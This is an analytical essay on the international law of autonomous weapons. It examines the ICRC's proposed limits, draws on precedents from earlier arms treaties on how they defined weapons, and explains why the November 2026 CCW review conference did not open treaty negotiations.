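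The December draft had no ban on targeting people. Reaching Critical Will recorded that some participants asked for one at the online consultation in January. Article 36 thought the by-nature limit was meant to address the difficulty of telling civilians from soldiers, since it allowed weapons to target only objects. The ICRC's wording is less certain to limit targets this way, because it leaves out "objects", and lawyers often count enemy soldiers as military objectives too.

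The two provisions would also have differed in legal force. The ICRC placed the ban beside the draft's other prohibitions but put the by-nature limit among the measures in paragraph 36. Governments never agreed whether those measures were compulsory.

### Why the ICRC treats people differently

The ICRC set out its legal reasoning in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: Selected Issues* (2025). The paper treats each strike on a particular person or object as a separate attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. Every strike must therefore be lawful, but the user has to judge whether it will be before the weapon has found anything. The user must foresee whatever might trigger the weapon throughout the area and period in which it operates.

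This may be possible for warships, but the ICRC doubts it is possible for people. A soldier can become protected within seconds, and the signs depend on context. Canada and the United States, for example, regard a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it. A civilian who steals weapons from a base remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but loses protection while stealing them to help the enemy. If an army used large numbers of weapons that could not recognize surrender or unconsciousness, it might also break the separate rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

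The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. Some uses could still be legal. For example, an automatic gun might guard a fenced strip of land after all the civilians have left. It fires at anyone who crosses during an assault, while a crew watches and can stop it if somebody surrenders. A lawyer could reasonably approve this use under existing law, but the ICRC's proposed ban would forbid it.

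A government can also reject an earlier step in the ICRC's reasoning. If it considers the whole operation a single attack, or thinks a low error rate is enough, it can accept every example about surrender and still conclude that some of these weapons are lawful.

### Which gap each rule would fill

The duty to spare civilians and surrendering soldiers already applies, so neither provision supplies a missing rule. When Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, presented its recommendations to governments, he said new rules would clarify how existing law constrains these weapons and would supplement that law, partly on ethical grounds. These reasons imply that existing law is both unclear and too permissive.

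The ICRC's papers show this double purpose. Its position paper describes its recommendations as "grounded in existing IHL", whereas the August paper calls the new prohibitions and restrictions "additional and complementary to existing IHL". Both descriptions can be correct, just as a speed limit builds on the duty to drive carefully but also forbids driving fast when nobody is in danger.

The by-nature limit would also both forbid something the law now allows and settle a point the law leaves unclear. Existing law lets an army attack a bus while it carries soldiers, but the limit would bar an autonomous weapon from selecting it. The law is unclear about whether a commander who launches a munition at nine has done everything feasible to verify a target it finds at ten. Under the ICRC's rule, that question would no longer arise for buses, hotels and bridges.

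### What a ban would add

A ban on using these weapons against people could be useful even if such use would nearly always risk breaking existing law. Its most practical benefit would be that engineers and buyers would know what is prohibited before anyone builds the weapon. The ICRC accepts that a rigorous weapons review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But each state reviews its own weapons, and governments disagree about what the law requires, so one may approve a drone that another would reject.

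A ban might also make violations easier to prove. Under existing law, an investigator who suspects that a drone killed a surrendering soldier has to find out what its users knew or should have known. Under the ban, a target profile of a human being would be strong evidence of a violation even if the drone had not yet killed anyone.

This advantage is probably smaller for software than for mines. The same camera and trained model may recognize both people and tanks, and a technician could remove people from the target list before an inspection and put them back afterwards. The ICRC's two provisions do not include inspections or penalties, and they would not force a government to publish an investigation. The lack of a published investigation was one of the main obstacles after Minab.

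The ICRC is also concerned that the weapons will spread. Police might acquire them, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might modify or misuse them. The CCW covers armed conflict, not ordinary policing, so a ban under it would protect people from police use mainly by preventing development. The proposed text forbids developing and using the weapons but does not mention selling them. The December draft discouraged transfers only of weapons that nobody could use lawfully, which would not necessarily include the gun on the fenced strip.

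### Human dignity

The ICRC's position paper leaves ethics outside its scope, although it mentions ethical objections when it recommends the ban. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons on ethical grounds, even though they accept that these weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law. The law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to, so a soldier who sees an enemy eating breakfast may decide not to shoot. They argue that an autonomous weapon would systematically use force to the full extent the law allows.

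Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back as part of human dignity. They find some support for a legal requirement of meaningful human control in the general principles of humanitarian law, and more in human rights law. On this view, the existing rules on targeting are too permissive even if a machine follows them perfectly.

One difficulty with the argument from mercy is that older weapons also leave little room for it. An artillery crew that shells a trench at night cannot see the soldiers in it, so it cannot choose to spare any of them. Defenders of the argument can reply that an officer chose to shell that trench at that moment and could have waited. Someone who sends a drone to hunt soldiers all day makes one decision about many people nobody has seen yet. This difference matters, but limiting the drone's mission to ten minutes would reduce it, so the argument supports strict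 time limits more clearly than a complete ban. Anyone who thinks no machine should ever select a human being to kill would still want the ban.

*The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog that draws on humanitarian work in the Global South, also warns that autonomous weapons would do the most harm to the people least able to make them or defend themselves against them. This unequal harm would be a reason for a ban even if the weapons made few mistakes, because cheap and precise force can still be very one-sided.

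### The case that existing law is enough

According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia said that humanitarian law applied fully and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm. It saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions. It took a similar position on explosive weapons in populated areas, where it thought the issue was strict compliance with existing rules.

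The United States likewise told the GGE in 2020 that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky). At the 2026 meeting, however, it asked for more work on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, though it did not say that clarifying them required new prohibitions. The Pentagon's directive already distinguishes between targeting people and targeting objects in its rules on which defensive weapons need senior review. The ICRC would use the distinction to decide which weapons to ban.

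A ban could lead to more civilian deaths if the forbidden weapon would have done less damage than its replacement. Suppose enemy soldiers are firing from somewhere in a row of houses, and jamming prevents anyone from steering a drone. An autonomous drone that recognizes armed people might kill the soldiers with a small charge. If the law forbids the drone, the army may instead shell the houses, which can be lawful, and the shelling may kill families sheltering inside. A human soldier might be no better than the drone at recognizing surrender. Shany and Shereshevsky cite Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, who suggest that participants in the debate tend to downplay human limitations.

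India worried more broadly that new rules could stigmatize emerging technologies or impede legitimate research. This objection to a ban on development is somewhat valid, because software that recognizes people could help a weapon avoid them as well as target them. The ICRC's text would not ban such software by itself, but a company might have trouble proving why it had developed the software.

The ICRC (2026) responded to the promise of cleaner warfare by saying that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have not brought better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to distrust the promise, but it does not show what would have happened if the same armies had used older weapons, or separate the effects of autonomy from those of commanders' choices.

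The ICRC gives a better answer in its position paper, where it says that the duty of precautions may already require an army to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, if one is available and would reduce civilian harm. It adds that militaries typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and almost always under supervision. Mines are the main exception. For most other weapons, armies would therefore lose little under the two rules at present, though they would lose more if better technology made the drone in the row of houses reliable.

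The ICRC does not deny that its rules would forbid some uses that existing law allows, but it argues that states have often banned weapons that were lawful in some situations, after weighing their military value against the risks. One example of a lawful strike is therefore not enough to refute the ICRC's argument, though opponents can still dispute whether the risks of autonomous weapons are large enough to justify the rules.

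In 2025, Russia objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a subjective term, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. This objection is much weaker against the ICRC's two rules, because a lawyer can usually tell whether a target profile describes a person without deciding how much human control is sufficient. But Russia opposes any additional prohibition, which suggests that clearer wording alone would not win its support.

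### What evidence could settle

Russia states that existing law fully applies. This responds to the claim that no rule covers these weapons, but the ICRC does not make that claim. The table lists the claims in the dispute separately.

| Claim | Gap at issue | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law covers autonomous weapons | Missing rule | Treaties, custom and the GGE's 2019 principles, which already support the claim |
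| Governments disagree about what the law requires | Unclear rule | Separate legal opinions from several governments on the same attacks |
| Weapons that target people cannot reliably spare those whom the law protects | Unclear rule | Trials with staged surrenders and injuries, compared with soldiers' performance |
| A ban would be easier to enforce | Unenforceable rule | Exercises in which inspectors search software for hidden profiles of people |
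| Autonomy reduces civilian harm | Rule judged too permissive | Civilian deaths in comparable operations with and without autonomous weapons |
| No machine should select a person to kill | Rule judged too permissive | Moral argument, since performance data cannot decide it |

Governments could collect some of this evidence fairly easily. During the September session, UNIDIR held four workshops in which delegates discussed how the law applies in realistic scenarios, according to UNODA's programme. If government lawyers answered questions about such scenarios separately and published their answers, everyone could see where they disagreed. An agreed interpretation might be enough for the scenarios where most gave similar answers.

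Claims about civilian harm need more careful measurement, because an army can kill more civilians with safer strikes if it launches more of them. Suppose artillery kills one civilian in every five strikes and an autonomous drone kills one in every twenty. If an army replaces 100 artillery strikes with 100 drone strikes, it kills five civilians instead of twenty. If the drones are so cheap that it launches 1,000, it kills fifty. Russia's claim that each strike had become safer and the ICRC's claim that more civilians had died would then both be correct.

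## How earlier weapons treaties handled definitions

In November 2007 Russia told a CCW meeting that it doubted states were ready to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, partly because they had not agreed on a definition. Six months later 107 governments, not including Russia, adopted a treaty that defined and banned these weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which favours a treaty on autonomous weapons, cites this example in its *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) to argue that states need not define autonomous weapons before they negotiate. It calls the demand for a definition a "red herring" raised by some states that do not want a treaty.

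### When negotiators settled each definition

| Treaty | Negotiations began | Definition settled | Treaty adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapons (CCW Protocol III) | September 1979 | By October 1980 | 10 October 1980 |
| Blinding lasers (CCW Protocol IV) | January 1995 | 5 October 1995 | 13 October 1995 |
| Anti-personnel mines | February 1997 | 9 September 1997 | 18 September 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | February 2007 | 28–30 May 2008 | 30 May 2008 |

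In the three later cases, negotiators finished the definition no more than nine days before they adopted the treaty. It is less clear when they finished the definition in the incendiary weapons protocol. The conference that wrote the protocol met in two sessions, in September 1979 and the autumn of 1980, according to the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Government experts had discussed napalm and similar weapons for years beforehand, so this definition probably owed more to preparatory work than the later ones did.

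The negotiators had something to start from, however. According to the United Nations (2010), Austria's delegates brought a draft mine ban to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. The version they circulated a few weeks later took its definition from a CCW protocol adopted that May. In *Why it's so hard to reach an international agreement on killer robots*, the lawyer Rain Liivoja (2018) also points out that people knew roughly what a cluster munition was from the outset. Negotiators may therefore need to share a rough idea of the weapon, but they can leave the exact definition until almost the end. The CCW's parties arguably have more than a rough idea of an autonomous weapon, since they agreed in September on what Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called "the basic elements for defining" one.

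### The trouble with "primarily designed"

The incendiary weapons protocol forbids, among other things, dropping weapons such as napalm from aircraft onto a military target among a concentration of civilians. It covers only weapons that are "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and it exempts munitions that start fires only incidentally, such as smoke shells. White phosphorus ignites in air and causes severe burns, but armies also use it to make smoke. The definition therefore leaves it out, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Follow-up initiatives and challenges*.

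An air force that drops napalm on a depot in a crowded town violates Protocol III of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). If it instead drops white phosphorus bombs designed for smokescreens, only the general rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply, even if people suffer the same burns. Human Rights Watch has been asking states to close this loophole since 2009, but that would require consensus among the CCW's parties.

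The first draft of the laser protocol, in January 1995, also used "primarily". Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. These could blind someone by accident, so negotiators had to distinguish them from weapons built to blind. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, ICRC lawyer Doswald-Beck (1996) reports that the United States proposed "specifically designed" and explained that this included lasers for which blinding was only one of several functions. France took the phrase to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second use, and Britain preferred "primarily".

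The ICRC urged the negotiators to write the American explanation into the text, and they did. The protocol bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Nobody proposed a technical description of the weapon. The ICRC expected that drafting one would be extremely difficult and cause considerable delay.

The negotiators wanted a figure for blindness, partly to establish whether someone had broken the rule. They chose vision worse than 20/200 on the Snellen scale, meaning that a person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. An eye specialist told them that this scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. They kept the figure despite this mismatch because it was the only internationally recognized measure, and added a description of serious, irreversible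 loss of sight.

A change in American policy probably helped the protocol more than any choice of words did. In January 1995 a US delegate still called such a protocol inadvisable, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Human Rights Watch then published a critical report on American laser programmes, and members of Congress pressed for a ban. On 1 September the Pentagon announced a ban on using lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. The treaty then took much of its definition from that announcement.

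The text still left one important ambiguity, because it exempts blinding that is incidental to using lasers against optical equipment. The exemption makes sense for a camera, but a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them and does nothing to the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argued that nobody could call such blinding incidental.

The ambiguity seems to have done little harm at first. The US Army had developed a rifle-mounted laser whose stated purpose was to jam optical systems, although it could blind people up to a kilometre away. Its defenders could have tried to use the exemption, but on 5 October 1995 the Pentagon ordered the army to end the programme. A Chinese company also appeared to have withdrawn its portable laser from sale.

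The protocol's ban covers only lasers that meet its definition, but Article 2 also requires states to take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness when they use any laser system, including an ordinary range-finder.

### A mine that a person sets off

The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person approaches or touches it. The ICRC feared that a government could avoid the definition by claiming that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other primary purpose. Austria's first draft of the mine ban still included "primarily". *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), a history by two members of the ICRC's delegation, reports that governments were about evenly divided on the word in February 1997. By March, Austria had removed it and added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines with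 anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tampers with it.

Participants told the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, that the definition was still among the toughest subjects at the final conference in Oslo that September. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States wanted to change the definition so it could keep some anti-tank weapons that included anti-personnel mines. The other governments refused, and the United States, which also wanted an exception for Korea, never joined. A looser definition would have met one American demand but let governments keep some of the mines the treaty was meant to abolish.

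The exemption for anti-handling devices caused a longer dispute. An anti-vehicle mine may have a tilt rod, a thin upright pole that sets off the mine when a vehicle pushes it over, but a farmer who brushes against the pole can set it off too. In Oslo, Britain proposed covering devices that activate when someone tampers with "or otherwise disturb[s]" the mine. Norway added the word "intentionally", so that a mine which exploded because of an innocent act would lose the exemption. Australia then asked the conference to recognize a consensus that anti-vehicle mines which function as anti-personnel mines are illegal, and nobody objected.

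Few governments publicly acknowledged this understanding afterwards. A few years later, Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices*, a fact sheet by Human Rights Watch, listed more than a hundred mines and fuzes from over twenty countries that had signed or joined the treaty. Human Rights Watch feared that many of them might be set off by an innocent act and asked the governments to say which ones were legal. Its account of the Oslo talks came from a campaigner who took part, so governments might remember them differently. The Geneva description of autonomous weapons could have the same problem, because it relies on the chair's unopposed explanation to distinguish a specific group of targets from a class. Such an understanding may have little practical effect unless governments repeat it later.

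### Two attempts to define the same weapon

In 2008, two groups of governments tried to define cluster munitions at almost the same time, one of them working by consensus within the CCW. After a meeting that January, the CCW group's draft definition was a page long, with 40 passages in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement, and more than 50 possible combinations of wording (Borrie, 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*). The CCW never adopted a protocol on cluster munitions.

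The other group had started in Oslo in February 2007, when 46 countries committed to banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They had not agreed on which ones did so, and "unacceptable" was about as vague as "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". Some governments wanted to exempt bomblets designed to self-destruct if they failed to explode. In Vienna that December, researchers presented a study comparing Norwegian test data on one such bomblet, the M85, with what surveyors had found in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. It showed that the self-destruct feature did not make the weapon acceptable. The dispute over this exemption was partly about facts, so evidence could help settle it.

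The draft treaty first covered every munition that releases explosive bomblets, then left a blank space for exclusions. Dunworth (2020), in *Humanitarian Disarmament Consolidated?*, describes this as essentially reversing the burden of proof, because a government that wanted to keep a type of munition now had to explain why it was not harmful, where campaigners had previously had to show that it was. New Zealand's ambassador Don MacKay heard governments' arguments for exclusions in open meetings, with a former soldier on hand to check the technical claims. According to Borrie, many people in the room knew that most of the proposed criteria were excuses for keeping existing stocks.

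MacKay produced a text on the fourth day of the final conference, in Dublin, but governments were still arguing about it on 26 May. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' official record, Spain doubted whether self-deactivation made a weapon safe and wanted a definition of the "pre-defined area" in which a bomblet could search for its target. The conference president presented a compromise on 28 May, and the governments adopted the treaty two days later.

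According to Riordan's *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, the treaty covers conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It excludes weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. In practice, this exempts advanced weapons that search for and attack armoured vehicles. Critics of autonomous weapons worry about weapons that can find their own targets, but that ability is one of the conditions for this exemption.

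The lack of a definition cannot by itself explain why the CCW failed, since both groups dealt with the same weapon. A more likely explanation is that Russia, China and several others did not want new restrictions, and any of them could block agreement under the consensus rule. The governments in Dublin had already committed to banning at least some cluster munitions. The comparison is imperfect because the Dublin group also avoided the hardest bargaining by proceeding without the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan. By March 2014 the treaty had 84 parties, but countries outside it could still legally use the weapon, subject to the general law of armed conflict, and some did.

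### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, completed in 1992, shows that a ban does not need a complete list of what it covers. It applies to all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A waterworks may store chlorine, but an army that fills a bomb with it has made a chemical weapon. The convention lists particular chemicals, mainly so that inspectors know what to monitor, but the ban also covers poisons invented after it was written.

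Separating the ban from the list makes sense because an inspector needs a list of things to look for, while a government deciding whether to build a weapon can apply a rule about purpose. *A Middle East Zone Free from Non-conventional Weapons (4)*, a post on the arms control blog The Trench, explains that the elements of a weapon's definition vary with how much a treaty tries to verify. The Future of Life Institute notes that states signed the Biological Weapons Convention despite disagreeing about the definition of weapons-grade agents and toxins. That treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after joining it. A more exact definition would not have exposed the programme without inspections.

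A similar rule for autonomous weapons could forbid software that recognizes people unless its purpose is to make a weapon hold fire when they appear. This would partly answer India's concern that new rules might impede legitimate research. But purpose is harder to judge for software than for chemicals. The quantity of a chemical often helps to reveal its purpose, because few civilian businesses need tonnes of an ingredient for nerve gas. Quantity doesn't help with software, because a military can copy one program onto ten drones or ten thousand. A program that tells a drone to avoid people may also need only a small change to make it attack them.

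### A function that software can add

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that the attempt to define autonomous weapons as a category was "misconceived from the very beginning". Older arms control agreements defined an object, such as a missile or a tank, and banned or counted it. Autonomy, however, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Nobody can tell from the outside how much a drone depends on its operator. The parts that choose a target may also be spread across a network, which is why the Geneva negotiators argued about which parts belonged to such a weapon.

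Liivoja draws a similar contrast with cluster munitions. Negotiators disagreed about where to set the limits, but they knew they could base them on technical properties such as the number and weight of the submunitions. For autonomous weapons, it is unclear even which properties to use. Sauer would therefore replace the definition with a duty to keep meaningful human control. Liivoja sees some merit in this but thinks it changes the problem without resolving it, because states must then decide what kind of human involvement they require and when. The later dispute in Geneva over "control and human judgement" largely confirmed this.

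The laser ban is another disputed precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents it as a model for banning autonomous weapons before they exist. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agrees that new regulation is needed but argues that campaigners overlooked crucial differences between lasers and autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers in at least two ways. A blinding laser causes a distinctive injury, whereas a victim's wounds do not show whether a person or a computer chose the target. States also banned the lasers before any army had used them to blind people in battle, but many existing weapons already select their own targets. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), a definition based on function would cover missiles that home in on radars, automatic defence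 guns and many loitering munitions.

The laser case nevertheless weakens one of Sauer's arguments. Lasers also had many legitimate military uses, and the same beam could measure a distance or destroy an eye. Negotiators banned laser weapons designed to blind and required precautions with all other lasers. They left production out of the ban, partly because checking it would have required intrusive inspections, but they still adopted a rule that inspectors could not easily enforce.

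In a related argument during the mine negotiations, the ICRC reminded governments that states had largely respected earlier bans on particular weapons, even though those bans had no provisions for verification. This is encouraging, but gas attacks and blinded soldiers leave evidence. If a drone like the V2U, which can fly autonomously or under remote control, attacks a group of soldiers, the damage may look the same in either mode. Outsiders might have to see the drone's software or records to know whether its user had broken a ban.

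### How the mine ban defines a function

The mine ban is a partial counterexample to the claim that treaties can define only objects. It covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", whatever their size, shape, material or amount of explosive. The ICRC calls such mines "victim" actuated and contrasts them with most other weapons, which someone has to aim and fire. This is close to the distinction between weapons that select their own targets and weapons whose users select the targets.

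A Claymore is a small curved mine that fires steel balls in one direction. The Mine Ban Treaty bans it if soldiers attach a tripwire so that a passer-by sets it off, but not if a soldier watches the area and detonates it by hand. An inspector who found a Claymore in a warehouse could not tell from the mine alone how soldiers would use it, but states accepted the rule. A drone with both a manual and an autonomous mode poses much the same problem for inspectors.

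The negotiators also agreed that the ban covers devices improvised or adapted to work as anti-personnel mines. As Maslen and Herby summarize the principle, a device counts as an anti-personnel mine if it functions as one. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people follows the same principle.

Even physical triggers left doubtful cases, as the dispute over tilt rods shows, but software makes the rule harder to apply. Technicians can see a tripwire and measure how much weight sets off a mine. To learn what a trained model classifies as a person, they would have to test it on many images, and an update could change the results.

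Advocates of autonomous weapons may also ask to exempt weapons that can reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. Australia asked for a similar exemption in Oslo, for mines whose effects could be limited to combatants. The other governments rejected it, partly because they believed no such mines existed or were under development. That reason would be less persuasive if a manufacturer could demonstrate a drone that made the distinction well.

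A definition based on what triggers the weapon also does not settle which weapons to ban. If the trigger may be a vehicle or a radar as well as a person, the definition covers most of the weapons that armies want to keep. States could then follow the example of the 2008 cluster munitions treaty and require governments to justify each exclusion. A naval gun might be excluded because it fires only at incoming missiles and a crew supervises it. Submunitions that look for armoured vehicles would come up for discussion again. They were exempted in 2008 partly because they can choose a target, and their owners would now have to defend that ability.

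## Why the November 2026 review conference did not open treaty negotiations

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference about every five years and can use it to start negotiations on a new protocol. The seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, ten weeks after the GGE agreed on its description of autonomous weapons. It was due to end on Friday 20 November, but talks ran overnight until just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. The parties endorsed the elements in the September report, including the description, and told the GGE to draw up an instrument by 2028, but they did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

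### What governments proposed

The most ambitious proposal came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Magnus Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, suggested allowing another year, as Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports.

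The United States argued for a non-binding instrument in a paper of 4 November, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The United States said that states could revise such an instrument as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armed forces use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

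| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

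The adopted mandate takes its deadline from Schialer and its number of meeting days from the United States. The GGE therefore has 20 days to write an instrument, although it needed 30 days to agree on the elements of one.

### How many countries wanted a treaty

The largest show of support came from the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and none has a veto. On 29 October, according to Løvold, 163 countries voted for a resolution that urged the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" for these weapons. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine countries, including China, abstained. The full Assembly, which has the same members, votes again on the committee's resolutions. The quoted passage does not require the instrument to be binding, so a vote in favour was not necessarily a vote for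 a treaty.

Counts of governments that want binding rules are lower, and they vary with what counts as support. On 22 October, 50 countries, including France, Germany and Italy but not Britain, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The ICRC counted more than 70 that supported starting negotiations on a legal instrument. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' count reached 98, published as *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist, a legal news service, describes those countries as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Løvold's October figure of 130 countries in favour of a treaty presumably includes statements that governments made in other years and other forums.

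Even by the campaigners' count, about 30 of the CCW's 128 parties, not just Russia and the United States, had not said they were open to a binding instrument.

### The week in Geneva

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working. As 日本時事新聞 notes, the final document does not name the countries that objected. Russia also argued during the week that existing humanitarian law governed autonomous weapons.

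Delegates negotiated the mandate behind closed doors, and the most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal. By Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon a new draft referred to a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain.

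During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol in stages. At about 2 a.m. the draft text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer committed anyone to binding rules. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Delegates had heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

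### The mandate and the reactions to it

The GGE's mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The final document leaves the nature of this instrument open, according to 日本時事新聞. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The GGE will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

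Under the consensus rule, any party can block that recommendation in the GGE and, if it survives, the protocol itself.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. According to Jurist, it pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the Swiss foreign ministry's press release, which described a mandate to begin drafting an instrument "aimed at regulating the use" of these weapons.

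At the preparatory meeting in September, Switzerland said that "a mere rollover of the existing mandate" would not match the urgency of the problem, according to the United Nations transcript. The new mandate goes slightly further than a rollover because it requires the GGE to write an instrument, not just list elements for one. But Switzerland had also named a legally binding instrument as its objective, and the mandate does not guarantee one.

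The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", but was encouraged by how many countries had wanted one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate they adopted instead "watered-down", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Before the conference, the coalition had urged governments to reject any mandate without a specified outcome as "a meaningless waste of resources". The governments that wanted a treaty accepted such a mandate anyway, perhaps because they would otherwise have left Geneva with none.

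### Whether the lack of a definition was the obstacle

The description adopted in September did not lead to negotiations, which suggests that the lack of an agreed definition was not the only obstacle. There are at least three possible explanations.

Definitions may not have been the main obstacle. On the last night, delegations disputed the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and earlier they had disputed "protocol". None of these words affects which weapons count as autonomous. The American arguments for a non-binding instrument would also apply under almost any definition, since guidelines are easier to revise than a treaty whatever weapons they cover. Both the United States and Russia had welcomed the September report, though Russia asked that the GGE "remain a forum for discussions".

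The lack of an agreed description may have been one obstacle among several, and resolving it may have helped a little. The United States said in September that agreement on a description had "long eluded us", and some of the earlier delay may have come from real difficulty in reaching one. The mandates are consistent with this, since each goes slightly further than the last. The 2021 mandate was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), the 2023 mandate was to set out the elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025), and the 2026 mandate is to draw up the instrument itself. But governments took the 2023 step without an agreed description, so they might have taken the latest one without one too.

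The September wording may instead have concealed a disagreement that came back in November. Thursday's draft gives some evidence of this. After a debate about what the instrument would do, the draft suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". Türkiye and Austria had already disagreed in September about whether the agreed elements should lead to a treaty. The ICRC complained in a paper for the November conference that the GGE had restated general principles because it could not agree on the content of prohibitions and restrictions.

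But Türkiye and Russia had both stated their positions in this disagreement openly. It was about whether the law needs new rules, not about what an autonomous weapon is. The seven countries that proposed a one-year deadline did not deny that questions remained, but they thought governments should settle them while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussion.

Governments could still disagree about the description itself. They may have accepted its broad wording because nothing yet depended on it, and might fight over the same paragraph if it determined which weapons they had to give up. Timing is one likely subject of dispute. According to 日本時事新聞, the endorsed text excludes a system if the people behind an attack determine both its specific target and its timing. A munition that searches for one known lorry for two days might then count as autonomous, depending on how precisely they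 must fix the time. The conference did not test any of this because it never reached the rules of a protocol.

The consensus rule best explains the outcome on the last night. A majority wanted negotiations and kept weakening its own text to get them, but Russia could block even a version that left open whether a future agreement would be legally binding. Three weeks earlier, in a forum that decides by majority, a call for negotiations had passed by 163 votes to five. The previous review conference, in December 2021, had also ended without negotiations, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the conference's mandate fell "shockingly short". The result was similar in 2026, even though governments now had an agreed description, which they had lacked in 2021.

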